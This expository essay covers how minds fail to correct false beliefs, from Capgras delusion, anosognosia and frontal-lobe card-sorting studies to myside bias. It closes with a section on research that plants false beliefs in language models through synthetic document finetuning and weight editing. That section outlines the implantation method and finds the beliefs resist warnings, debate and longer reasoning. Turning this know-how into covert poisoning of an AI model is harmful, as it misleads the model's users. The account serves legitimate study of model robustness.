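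Ramachandran put ice-cold water, which stimulates the organs of balance, into the left ear of a patient who denied that her arm was paralysed. For a while she admitted the paralysis and said it had lasted for days. A few hours later she denied it again, and claimed she had told him earlier that the arm was fine. Her brain must have stored something about the previous days that she normally couldn't use. But this was a bedside test on one patient, and nobody knows exactly why the water has this effect.

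In a 2009 paper, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues reported showing a woman with severe anosognosia a video of herself trying to move her arm. She immediately said that she hadn't been realistic about her paralysis, and she never went back to denying it. Seeing her arm lie still in bed had not persuaded her, but the video let her see it from outside and after the event. She must have been able to correct the belief all along, but had needed the evidence in a different form.

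### Two things going wrong

An odd experience alone might produce a delusion. The psychologist Brendan Maher argued from the 1970s on that people with delusions reason normally about very abnormal experiences. If your wife's face suddenly felt like a stranger's, you too might look for a drastic explanation.

Max Coltheart, Robyn Langdon and Ryan McKay think this explanation must be incomplete. In their two-factor theory, one fault produces the delusional idea and a second stops the person from rejecting it. In Capgras delusion, the first fault is the missing response to familiar faces. In anosognosia, it may be the loss of the signals that normally indicate a failed movement, so trying to lift the arm feels like lifting it.

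Coltheart and his colleagues' main argument for a second fault is that some people have the first without being deluded. In 1995 Daniel Tranel, Hanna Damasio and Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients recognised familiar faces but, as in Capgras delusion, showed no skin response to them. None thought their relatives were impostors. Similarly, many stroke patients who have lost movement and feeling in an arm know that they are paralysed. Coltheart's group concludes that deluded patients must have a second fault, and since many have damage on the right side of the frontal lobes, the group suspects that this area helps people evaluate beliefs.

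The comparison is weaker than it looks because Tranel and the Damasios studied only a handful of patients, and people with this type of damage often show flat skin responses to upsetting pictures too. If they react little to anything, their lack of reaction to a wife's face may not stand out, and they may never have the experience that Capgras patients have. Paul Noordhof and Ema Sullivan-Bissett, who defend the one-factor view, add that people without any disorder differ a great deal in how they reason. On their view, an ordinary person whose style of thinking makes delusion more likely could become deluded from a sufficiently strange experience, without any second deficit.

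Philip Corlett and other supporters of prediction-error accounts also reject the division into two faults. The brain predicts what will happen next and learns from its mistakes. If it signals surprise when nothing surprising has occurred, harmless events will seem to need explaining. In 2007, Corlett and colleagues measured brain activity in people with psychosis and found that activity in part of the right frontal lobe differed less than usual between expected and unexpected events. The smaller the difference, the more severe the person's delusions. They have also suggested that every time a false surprise brings the delusion to mind, the person strengthens it by using it again as the explanation. Error correction, which ought to remove false beliefs, would then keep reinforcing one.

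### Does the delusion follow from normal reasoning?

Supporters of the two-factor theory disagree about what the second factor does. Coltheart, Peter Menzies and John Sutton argued in 2010 that a Capgras patient may adopt the delusion by a normal inference. They reasoned that an impostor is very improbable but would explain the missing feeling far better than a real wife would.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds that the woman is an impostor start at one to 100, and the missing feeling is 1,000 times as likely with an impostor as with the patient's real wife. By Bayes' rule, the odds become ten to one. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton think that the patient has made no mistake at this point. The mistake comes later, when he doesn't take into account evidence from friends, doctors and the wife herself that she is his wife.

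McKay replied in 2012 that the starting odds are far too high, because hardly anyone has ever come home to an exact double of their wife. If the odds start at one to a million, the same evidence raises them only to one to 1,000, and a normal reasoner still believes that the woman is his wife. McKay also pointed out that if the inference were normal, the frontal patients with the same missing response should have drawn it too, at least for a while. He therefore thinks that the second fault is present from the beginning, and that it makes the patient give too much weight to how well an idea explains the experience and too little to how probable the idea was beforehand.

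The view that the inference is normal faces a further difficulty. A man who has just had a serious head injury should consider that it may have dulled his feelings. That explains the experience at least as well as an impostor does, and it is far more likely. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton can answer that the patient never consciously considers the evidence, which is a missing skin response. The first thing he is aware of is the thought that this woman is not his wife, so he may have no idea that he ought to doubt his own feelings.

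The dispute affects what we can infer about separability from Capgras delusion. If Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton are right, the patient forms beliefs normally and fails only to correct one, which would be a clean separation. If McKay is right, the fault affects both how the patient forms beliefs and how he revises them.

A delusion may not be a belief. Many Capgras patients never look for the missing wife or call the police, although others have attacked the supposed impostor. Martin Davies and Andy Egan suggested that a patient may hold the delusion in one fragment of the mind while other fragments continue as before, each updated by Bayes' rule. The philosopher Rivadulla objects that this account fails to explain why the delusion lasts or why the patient's behaviour is so inconsistent, because it is committed to Bayesian reasoning. Rivadulla prefers Bendaña and Mandelbaum's version of fragmentation,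 which doesn't assume that people follow Bayes' rule.

### A single blind spot or a weak check on everything?

If the second fault is a general weakness in evaluating beliefs, Capgras delusion is a much poorer example of a local failure. The patient would be generally bad at rejecting false ideas, and we would notice only one false belief because he had only one sufficiently odd experience. This is roughly how Coltheart and his colleagues explain why a general fault can produce a single delusion. Most false ideas are easy to reject, so even a weak check may be enough to reject them.

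In 2013, Roland Vocat, Arnaud Saj and Patrik Vuilleumier tested stroke patients for a general weakness by giving them riddles that had nothing to do with paralysis. The patients heard five clues to a word, and after each clue they guessed the word and said how confident they were. Patients with anosognosia were unusually confident after the first, vague clues. They were also more likely to keep a wrong guess when later clues contradicted it than paralysed patients who knew that they were paralysed. These results suggest that the fault extends well beyond beliefs about the arm, but strokes that cause anosognosia are often large, so some of the trouble with riddles may come from other damage.

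But anosognosia can be very selective. Bisiach and colleagues reported in 1986 that some patients denied their paralysis but admitted that they couldn't see things on their left, while others did the reverse. A weak general check doesn't predict this by itself, so a two-factor theorist has to add that each patient lacked the warning signal for one disability but not for the other.

Tests of people with delusions from schizophrenia don't show general stubbornness either. In one common test, the experimenter draws beads from one of two jars, one 85 per cent red and the other 85 per cent green, and the person has to decide which jar it is. Philippa Garety and colleagues found that people with delusions often decide after only one or two beads. That is hasty, but two red beads already make the mostly red jar about 97 per cent likely. When later beads pointed to the other jar, people with delusions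 tended to change their estimates more than others did, whereas a general inability to revise beliefs would have made them change less. These patients often have several delusions and other symptoms, though, so the result may not apply to somebody like DS.

Brain scans offer some support for two separate faults. In 2017, Ryan Darby and colleagues examined 17 published cases in which brain damage had led to Capgras delusion or a similar misidentification. The damage was in many different places, and the researchers used scans of healthy people to find which other areas each damaged spot is normally connected to. All 17 were connected to an area involved in familiarity, and 16 to an area on the right side of the frontal lobes that responds to violated expectations. Damage that caused other kinds of delusion was also connected to the frontal area, but not usually to the familiarity area. This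 pattern would be expected if the same faulty check let through different delusions, depending on the odd experience that accompanied it. However, a connection between two areas doesn't show that either one evaluates beliefs.

Later work makes a single check on beliefs seem less likely. In 2024, Rosa Rossi-Goldthorpe, Corlett and colleagues compared two learning tasks. People with paranoid beliefs had trouble with a task in which the best choice kept changing, while people with other delusion-like beliefs had trouble learning which of several cues to ignore. If different false beliefs are associated with different learning problems, there may be several ways to lose the ability to correct an error, some much narrower than others.

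## Does correcting errors draw on the same abilities as intelligence?

People with delusions usually cling to one or a few false beliefs. In the 1960s the Montreal psychologist Brenda Milner described patients with a much more general problem. In a simple card game that gave them no reason to prefer one rule to another, they kept applying a rule after she had told them it was wrong. Yet their IQs were normal, which looked like evidence that people can lose the general ability to correct errors and keep their intelligence.

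### A card game with a changing rule

Milner's patients had epilepsy, and surgeons treated them by removing the part of the brain where the seizures began. She gave them the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Kolb describes in *Brenda Milner* (2022). Four cards lie on the table, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The patient has to match each card in a deck of 128 similar cards to one of these four. A card with two red circles could go with the triangle by colour, the stars by number or the blue circles by shape. The examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect". After ten correct matches in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning. The test ends after six such runs or when the deck runs out.

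To do well on the test, a patient has to notice that her rule has stopped working, realise that the problem is the rule and not a slip in applying it, and try another. The test therefore involves all three parts of correcting an error, although the belief she has to give up is only a few minutes old.

In *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting*, her 1963 paper, Milner reported on 71 patients whom she tested before and after surgery, and 23 who had had their operations some time earlier. Kolb reproduces these averages from a chapter she published the following year:

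| Area removed | Runs completed, before and after surgery | Errors, before and after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral frontal (upper outer surface) | 3.3, then 1.4 | 54.9, then 73.2 |
| Orbitofrontal (above the eyes) and temporal | 5.3, then 4.9 | 24.7, then 27.6 |
| Back of the brain | 4.5, then 4.6 | 39.8, then 31.0 |

The dorsolateral patients already did worst before surgery, presumably because that part of the brain was diseased, but they were the only group that became much worse afterwards. Many of their errors were perseverative, meaning they kept sorting by the old rule.

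Milner also noticed that some of these patients could say what the test required while still sorting wrongly. They seem to have detected the error without acting on it. In another of her tests, patients had to find a hidden path across a board of nail heads. A counter clicked loudly at each mistake, and they were supposed to go back one step. Frontal patients broke the rules of this test far more often than anyone else.

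*Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (Duncan, Emslie and colleagues, 1996) describes goal neglect, in which a person understands and remembers a requirement but disregards it. The study found this in some healthy people. In its task, people read letters aloud from one side of a screen until a plus or minus sign showed them which side to read next. Some ignored the sign, though they could explain afterwards what it meant. Most of these people had low scores on tests of general intelligence, which suggests that failing to act on a known error may indicate lower intelligence.

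### Which kind of intelligence was normal?

Milner's paper doesn't say which IQ test the patients took. Kopp, Maldonado and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence*, think it was probably the Wechsler–Bellevue, an early test that gave a lot of weight to vocabulary and general knowledge. Psychologists call this learned ability crystallized intelligence and distinguish it from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning. They often test fluid intelligence by showing a series of shapes and asking which comes next. Someone could lose much of their fluid intelligence and still know what "reluctant" means. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is closer to the fluid kind because it stresses unfamiliar environments.

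Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995), in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, tested a few patients with frontal lobe damage who had superior IQs on the standard Wechsler test. Their fluid intelligence scores were 20 to 60 points lower than their Wechsler IQs. People chosen for a high score on one test usually score somewhat lower on another, but that might explain ten points, and hardly 60. So at least the part of these patients' intelligence that deals with new problems was not normal.

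If the loss of fluid intelligence explains the card-sorting problem, patients should sort as well as healthy people with the same fluid intelligence. Roca, Parr and colleagues tested this in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010) with 44 patients with frontal lobe lesions and 33 healthy people of similar age and education-based IQ. The patients averaged 91 on the fluid intelligence test, and the healthy people averaged 104. The patients also made more card-sorting errors, averaging 12.9 compared with 8.0, a gap of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores typically vary). Adjusting for fluid intelligence reduced the gap to less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

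This is good evidence against Milner's interpretation, but it has problems. In the version of the test that Roca and colleagues used, the examiner announces that the rule has changed, so their result is mostly about finding the new rule rather than noticing the change. Their patients also didn't make a higher percentage of perseverative errors than healthy people, even before any adjustment, so there was no excess perseveration for fluid intelligence to explain. *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* (2022) points out that Milner's claim was about perseverative errors, while Roca's was about total errors. And with so few patients, the true gap remaining after adjustment could be as large as half a standard deviation.

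It isn't certain that card sorting depends especially on the frontal lobes. *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test Performance as a Measure of Frontal Lobe Damage* (1991) reports that, in 91 patients, performance did not differ significantly between those with frontal damage and those with other brain damage. Some people with extensive frontal damage did well.

Fluid intelligence doesn't explain everything that goes wrong after frontal damage. Roca and colleagues gave 21 of their patients and 25 new healthy people further tests, and five deficits remained after adjusting for fluid intelligence. In one test, people had 15 minutes and were supposed to try all five hotel jobs, such as sorting coins and proofreading. They could uncover a clock on the desk whenever they liked. An even split would be three minutes per job. Healthy people's times differed from this by a total of 319 seconds on average, and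 patients' by 585, a gap of more than one standard deviation. The other four tests involved explaining proverbs, spotting tactless remarks in stories, completing sentences with words that don't fit, and holding back a response. Across the five tests, the patients who did worst for their level of fluid intelligence tended to have more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe.

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three similar patients in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). All three did well on intelligence tests but spent far too long on individual tasks when they had several to do.

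The hotel test is better evidence than card sorting for an ability separate from fluid intelligence, because noticing that you have spent eight minutes sorting coins is a kind of error detection. But these patients weren't refusing to give up a false belief. If somebody had told them the time, they would presumably have accepted it.

Evidence also conflicts on which deficits fluid intelligence explains. Roca and colleagues found that it accounted for frontal patients' difficulty in listing words that begin with a given letter. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* (2018) reports a much larger deficit on the same kind of test, about 1.3 standard deviations, which remained after a similar adjustment for fluid intelligence.

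### Knowing when you are wrong

Another approach is to test whether some people recognise their mistakes better than others who do equally well at the same task. Judging one's own accuracy is part of what psychologists call metacognition. Suppose two people each answer 71 out of 100 questions correctly. One is 90 per cent sure of her right answers and 60 per cent sure of her wrong ones, while the other is about 80 per cent sure of all of them. Their accuracy and average confidence are almost the same, but only the first can use her confidence to decide which answers to check.

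Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, studied error correction in two groups of Americans, of 381 and 417 people. Participants chose which of two patches of flickering dots had more dots, then rated their confidence. In a second task, they saw another sample of dots between choosing and rating. Their confidence should fall if the new dots suggest that they chose wrongly. Participants also answered questionnaires about politics, which the researchers used to score how rigid they were and how intolerant of opposing views. These dogmatism scores were highest on the far left and the far right.

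More dogmatic people were slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They also lowered their confidence less when the new dots counted against their choice. In both groups, they raised their confidence about as much as other people did when the new dots supported their choice. Hardly anyone cares which patch has more dots, so a wish to protect their opinions probably doesn't explain these results.

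Each effect, though, accounted for only about 1 per cent of the differences between people. Dogmatic people did as well as others at the dots partly because the researchers had adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 71 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore separates self-monitoring from skill at one visual task, but it doesn't show how self-monitoring relates to general ability, because the researchers controlled for education but not intelligence. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, cites further studies in which people with poor metacognition held their moral convictions more rigidly, but these too measured metacognition with simple visual tasks.

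There is a theoretical reason to expect error correction to be partly independent of intelligence. A person who checks her work by the same method and with the same information will probably repeat her mistakes. In the simulations in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* (2021), the process that checks a decision has to use partly independent information, but it doesn't have to be more reliable than the process that made the decision. Someone who adds a column of figures from the top and then again from the bottom is no better at adding the second time, but she is less likely to make the same slip. This is an argument for checking in a different way, and it doesn't require a separate mechanism for correction because the same general ability can do both.

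### Taking back a false accusation

De keersmaecker and Roets (2017), in *‘Fake news’*, studied judgments closer to ordinary life than those about dots. They asked 390 people for their opinion of an invented young woman. Some had first read that she stole drugs from the hospital where she worked and sold them. The researchers then told these people that the accusation was false and asked them to rate her again.

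People generally improved their ratings, but those with lower cognitive ability improved them less. According to PsyPost (2017), people with higher ability ended up with ratings similar to those of people who had never read the accusation, and the pattern held when the researchers controlled for open-mindedness and authoritarianism.

This fits the view that intelligence and error correction go together. But the researchers measured ability with a short vocabulary test, which tests crystallized ability, the kind Milner's patients had kept. They also asked how much people liked the woman, and someone can fully accept that she stole nothing and still feel uneasy about her.

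### Clever people and their own side

The people who judged the invented woman had no personal stake in the answer. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent decades studying how people reason when they do have one, and he argues that intelligence and rationality are different. People taking an IQ test are told what problem to solve and to try hard, so the test measures the best they can do. Rationality also depends on what they do unprompted, including whether they think to question a belief at all.

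His strongest evidence concerns myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence more kindly when it favours one's own side. In one experiment with his colleague Richard West, American students read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill people in other vehicles when it crashed. More than three-quarters of them thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same about an American car in Germany, and only about half thought Germany should ban it. Students with high scores on university entrance tests were about as biased as the rest.

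In 2007 Stanovich and West published two studies in which more than 1,400 students judged factual claims related to their sex, religion, smoking or drinking. The students tended to favour their own side. In eight comparisons, the researchers found very little sign that more able students showed less of this bias.

Ability seems to matter more when people are asked to be impartial. In earlier work, Stanovich and West told people to set aside their opinions and judge only the quality of an argument, and more able people did this better. The students with myside bias may therefore have been able to correct for it but not done so. They also may not always have been making an error. Someone with good reasons for a belief can reasonably be suspicious of a claim that contradicts it, as Gershman's account of rational stubbornness implies. That defence is hard to apply to the cars, because the evidence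 was the same for both.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues made a more worrying claim in a paper published in 2017. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Most people thought the cream worked, because 223 is the biggest number. But the rash improved in 75 per cent of those who used it and 84 per cent of those who didn't, so the cream did harm. People who were good with numbers got this right more often. Other participants saw the same numbers relabelled as a study of whether banning concealed handguns had reduced crime. These participants were more likely to get the answer right if it suited their party, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the more numerate.

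Kahan and his colleagues called this motivated numeracy. They suggested that people accept the obvious answer when they like it and work out the percentages when they don't. Only people who are good at arithmetic can do that calculation, so skill widens the gap between the parties.

Later replications have mostly not supported the claim that skill makes the bias worse. Emil Persson and colleagues published their analysis plan before running a replication, and reported in 2021 that the bias did not clearly grow with numeracy. Another group tested roughly 700 people in western Europe on a version about immigration. Politics affected their answers too, but the more numerate people were no more polarised than the rest.

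The safer conclusion is that being good with numbers does not remove political bias, which is enough to cast doubt on the idea that intelligence takes care of error correction. People in these experiments were able to find the right answer, and often did when the subject was skin cream. Prompting them to reflect may not reliably help either. *Rating our certainty* (2026) describes how asking people to rate their confidence can amplify polarization, although researchers had hoped it would do the opposite.

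### What a correlation can and cannot show

Most of these studies compare people with each other. Kopp and colleagues combined 72 samples and found a correlation of 0.44 between IQ and the number of runs that people completed in card sorting. Measurement error in both tests lowers the observed correlation, and they estimated the true figure at about 0.60. They concluded that card sorting measures something partly separable from intelligence, because at that level IQ would account for only 36 per cent of the differences in card sorting. But the parts of a single IQ test often correlate with each other at similar levels, so a correlation of 0.60 isn't low enough to show that card sorting isn't part of intelligence.

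Different mechanisms could also produce a correlation of 0.60. Charles Spearman, who introduced the idea of general intelligence in 1904, thought that one common factor contributes to every mental test. Godfrey Thomson replied that each test may draw on many small, independent processes, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. If card sorting and an IQ test each used 50 such processes, all equally important, and shared 30 of them, the correlation would be exactly 0.60 even though no single ability produced it.

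On Thomson's view, damage in different places should impair performance on different tests. Roca and colleagues looked for this and found no significant differences between groups of patients with damage in four different parts of the frontal lobes. But some of those groups had only seven or eight patients, so real differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

A low correlation is no easier to interpret. Error correction might depend completely on some part of intelligence that nearly all healthy adults have, and still hardly correlate with intelligence. Similarly, people need legs to run, but counting their legs would barely help you predict who will win a race, since nearly everyone has two. Stanovich and West tested university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population, which would also make a correlation harder to find.

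Studying brain damage is more informative than comparing people who already differ, because the damage changes an ability. However, strokes and surgery rarely affect only the ability being studied. Milner's patients seemed to have good intelligence but poor error correction, but Duncan and colleagues cast doubt on this when they measured fluid intelligence in similar patients. Neither Milner nor Roca and colleagues describe the opposite case, a patient who became poor at solving new problems but corrected her mistakes as well as before.

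## Do false beliefs planted in language models survive reasoning?

Researchers can make a cleaner comparison with language models than Milner could with her patients. They can plant one false belief in a model's weights and test the altered model against an unaltered copy. If the altered model reasons as well as the copy about everything else but can't find its error, it is an example of local failure.

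### Changing one fact at a time

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes a single fact in a language model's weights. They had found that certain middle layers contribute heavily to recalling facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. They treated such a layer as a lookup table in which a subject's name retrieves a fact about it. ROME calculates a small change to the layer so that the name retrieves a different fact. The edited model then gives Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, even when somebody rephrases the question.

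A year later, Roi Cohen, Mor Geva and colleagues tested whether models also update what follows from an edited fact. If an edit gives somebody a different father, for example, the model's answer about that person's siblings should change too. They tried about 5,000 edits and found that the methods of the time often changed the fact but not the answers that depended on it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

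A model that recites an edited fact but reasons from the old one hardly believes the edited fact. Such a model can't show whether a false belief would survive reasoning, because its reasoning never uses the edited fact.

### Forty thousand documents for one claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to plant beliefs that a model would really use. Their main method, synthetic document finetuning, has three steps.

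1. They start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, the description includes an invented discoverer, invented brain scans and an invented hedge fund that profits from the effect.
2. A language model plans, writes and revises 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. They average about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each, and a full set costs around $80.
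3. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetune the target model on all of them. The target was usually Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights.

The long description answers questions that a bare claim leaves open, such as whether a year would still last 365 days if gravity weakened faster with distance than it does. It also gives the model answers to objections. In Gershman's terms, the researchers plant the side assumptions along with the core belief.

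They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example of a planted claim | What the model had learned against it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
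| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science |

The first grade is a poor test of error correction, because nothing in the model contradicts the claim. The unaltered model often preferred the false version already, because the researchers had picked surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The other three grades are better tests.

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also tried two methods that need less compute. They placed a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation, using the best of 20 written by another model, and they tested AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief, and using more rewordings of each sentence didn't reliably help. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, because such methods are designed for short facts like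 the capital of France, and these claims were long stories.

### Does the model use what it has learned?

Slocum and colleagues measured a model's belief rate, the share of its answers that agree with the planted claim. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged the answers, and the researchers excluded any it found ambiguous. Hedging therefore would not have lowered a model's score, so a high belief rate means that most of the unambiguous answers agreed with the false claim.

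One planted claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450 °F (about 230 °C) instead of 350 °F (about 175 °C). The researchers asked the model for the right temperature and also gave it tasks in which the temperature mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about consequences, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs, and for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity from several guesses. An estimate of what bakeries spend on maintenance, for instance, has to account for how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

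The finetuned models used the planted claims in all three kinds of test, though much less reliably in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. When asked to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance, the model with the Fibonacci belief listed the invented brain scans and the invented hedge fund's success among the reasons such programmes had grown. The documents were all in English, but the models expressed the same beliefs when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

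Models used a planted claim more widely when the training documents were more varied. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description agreed with the claim about as often when asked directly as one trained on varied documents, but used it much less in indirect reasoning. This resembles fragmentation in people. The model applies a claim to questions that resemble the forms in which the claim appeared in training, so a claim that appeared in hundreds of settings is available in most of them.

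Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that a belief that spreads this widely should be more likely to be corrected, because it has more chances to contradict something true.

### Debates, warnings and longer reasoning

Slocum and colleagues deliberately created some of these conflicts. In one test, they told the model it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed it a text containing the planted claim and asked what was wrong with the text. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions.

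Most of the planted beliefs survived. The warning lowered belief rates only slightly, and the models usually failed to find the error in the text unless the claim was among the least plausible. In debates they often tried to convert their opponent, citing details from the invented world. Models that had only received the claim as an instruction often gave it up. So did a model told to pretend the claim was true, when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. This suggests that the finetuned models weren't only pretending to believe the claims.

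Some finetuned models, when told that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was, sometimes named the right topic. But they named it about as often when told that the information was true, so they were responding to a topic that training had made prominent rather than detecting an error. These correct answers came mostly from models trained only on the false documents. Mixing in web pages and starting each false document with a fixed marker nearly eliminated them.

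Explaining the method to the model didn't help either. The researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning before planting a claim, and separately pasted the post into a finetuned model's prompt. Neither weakened the planted beliefs. Even documents openly marked as false still planted the more plausible claims. Information about how people plant false beliefs in models doesn't identify which of a model's beliefs to doubt, just as the author's preface didn't identify which page to correct.

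To test longer reasoning, Slocum and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They planted six claims, two from each of the three grades that contradict something the model had learned. Then they made it think more in four different ways:

- asking for anything from no steps to 30,
- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis,
- telling it to think aloud for as little as five seconds or as long as a working day,
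- cutting its reasoning off, or forcing it to continue, at an exact length.

In every case the researchers told the model to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether it contradicted anything else the model knew. The belief rate hardly changed as reasoning increased from none to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model only repeated itself. Extra reasoning also made little difference when the researchers showed the model full descriptions of the true and the false world and asked which was more likely.

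The model switched between the false claim and the truth partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and away from it on plausible ones.

In one example about cakes, Qwen's reasoning included the common advice of 350 °F but concluded that 450 °F was better. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory of fragmentation predicts that when two conflicting beliefs come up together, the weaker one loses. That seems to have happened here, but finetuning had made the true belief the weaker one.

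These results are evidence against the idea that a competent reasoner will drop a false belief once it reasons about it, but they have two limitations. Twelve hundred tokens is less than a thousand words, and more recent models often reason for much longer. More importantly, many of these claims are hard to refute by reasoning alone. A model can't work out from first principles which golf tour Dustin Johnson joined. It can only rely on its memory, which the researchers had altered.

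Slocum and colleagues also suggest that models don't question their beliefs because nobody has trained them to. Reasoning training rewards a model for solving the problem it is given, and a false belief about oven temperatures seldom stops it from solving a mathematics problem. Later training might teach models to examine their beliefs, but it might not, because challenging a deeply held factual belief could be a niche skill that doesn't help with most tasks.

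### Gravity by the cube

The false law of gravity is much closer to the flat Earth than the cake is, because anyone who knows some mechanics and astronomy has the means to refute it. Real gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance cuts the pull to a quarter. Under the false inverse-cube law, it would cut the pull to an eighth, and a slight nudge would send a planet on a circular orbit spiraling into its star or away from it.

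The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on this claim used the false law to solve physics problems, and the belief even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when they asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

The model could detect the error but still used the false law when solving physics problems. Elga and Rayo could describe this with a table that has one row for solving problems and another for criticising texts, as they could for the stroke patients who judged the examiner more accurately than themselves. Since the criticism did not change the weights, the model would presumably use the false law again in a new conversation.

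Egregious claims were also harder to plant. The more plausible claims typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious ones was still growing at 40,000. For one egregious claim, training on 40,000 different documents produced a belief rate of 80 per cent, while the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents produced a rate of 50 per cent. The best predictor of success was the probability the unaltered model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in success among the 24 claims. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility out of ten predicted much less.

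The claims with the most consequences were the hardest to plant and the easiest to expose, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But basic science also appears in far more of a model's original training text than Roman concrete does. The model may have kept the true law of gravity because that law appeared so often in training, whether or not its reasoning ever ran into a contradiction. Comparing an often repeated fact that has few consequences with a rarely mentioned fact that has many would help separate these explanations. The four grades don't separate them, because the facts that the egregious claims contradict tend to be familiar and also have many consequences.

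### What else the training damages

A planted belief is a local failure only if the rest of the model still works. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a small experiment on Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, looked for wider damage using a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. To build it, the experimenter ran true and false statements about the meanings of Spanish words through the network, averaged the activity for each group, and took the difference between the averages. The probe gives any new statement a score between 0 and 1, depending on whether its activity looks more like that of the true group or the false one.

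The experimenter tried the probe on 40 simple statements, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*, before and after training each model on a false claim. These are the average scores for the larger model:

| Trained on | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking instructions | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
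| Arithmetic that varies from place to place | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Dialogues about booking trips | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

After training on any of the three false claims, the model separated truth from falsehood less clearly. Training on the travel dialogues did not have this effect, but training on correct mathematics (last row) did about as much damage as the average false claim. It is therefore doubtful that false claims in particular blur the distinction, as the experimenter concludes. Any material very unlike ordinary conversation might have the same effect. With 40 statements and one trained model for each claim, differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful.

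The experiment also measured 20 beliefs that each false claim should make more likely. For example, if a new dwarf planet had been discovered, schools would be more likely to have updated their science lessons. In the smaller model, scores for these related beliefs rose after training on all three claims, but scores for unrelated beliefs changed too. In the larger model, only the strange arithmetic clearly spread to related beliefs. After training on the false baking instructions, the planted claim's score rose by 0.38, while the average score for its expected consequences fell by 0.02. Slocum and colleagues found a wider spread in their much larger model, but they judged what the model wrote, whereas the probe measures internal activity, so the two results may not conflict.

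Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found clearer and more specific damage. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false claim. They then asked each copy whether certain things were real or fictional, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. Half were real, like the mineral olivine. The other half were fictional, like the mineral orrenite, and had names that nobody had used before, so they couldn't have appeared in any copy's training documents.

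| | Original model | After training on one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that real things are real | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Probability that invented things are real | 0.008 | 0.343 |
| Difference | 0.938 | 0.620 |

The models stayed confident about real things but became much more likely to believe in things that don't exist. They were still good at recognising famous fiction such as Hogwarts, and their scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics didn't noticeably change. This is probably because the documents describe many invented researchers and institutes as real, so a model can learn from them that an unfamiliar name probably belongs to something real. That lesson applies well beyond the planted claim, and ordinary tests of ability don't detect it.

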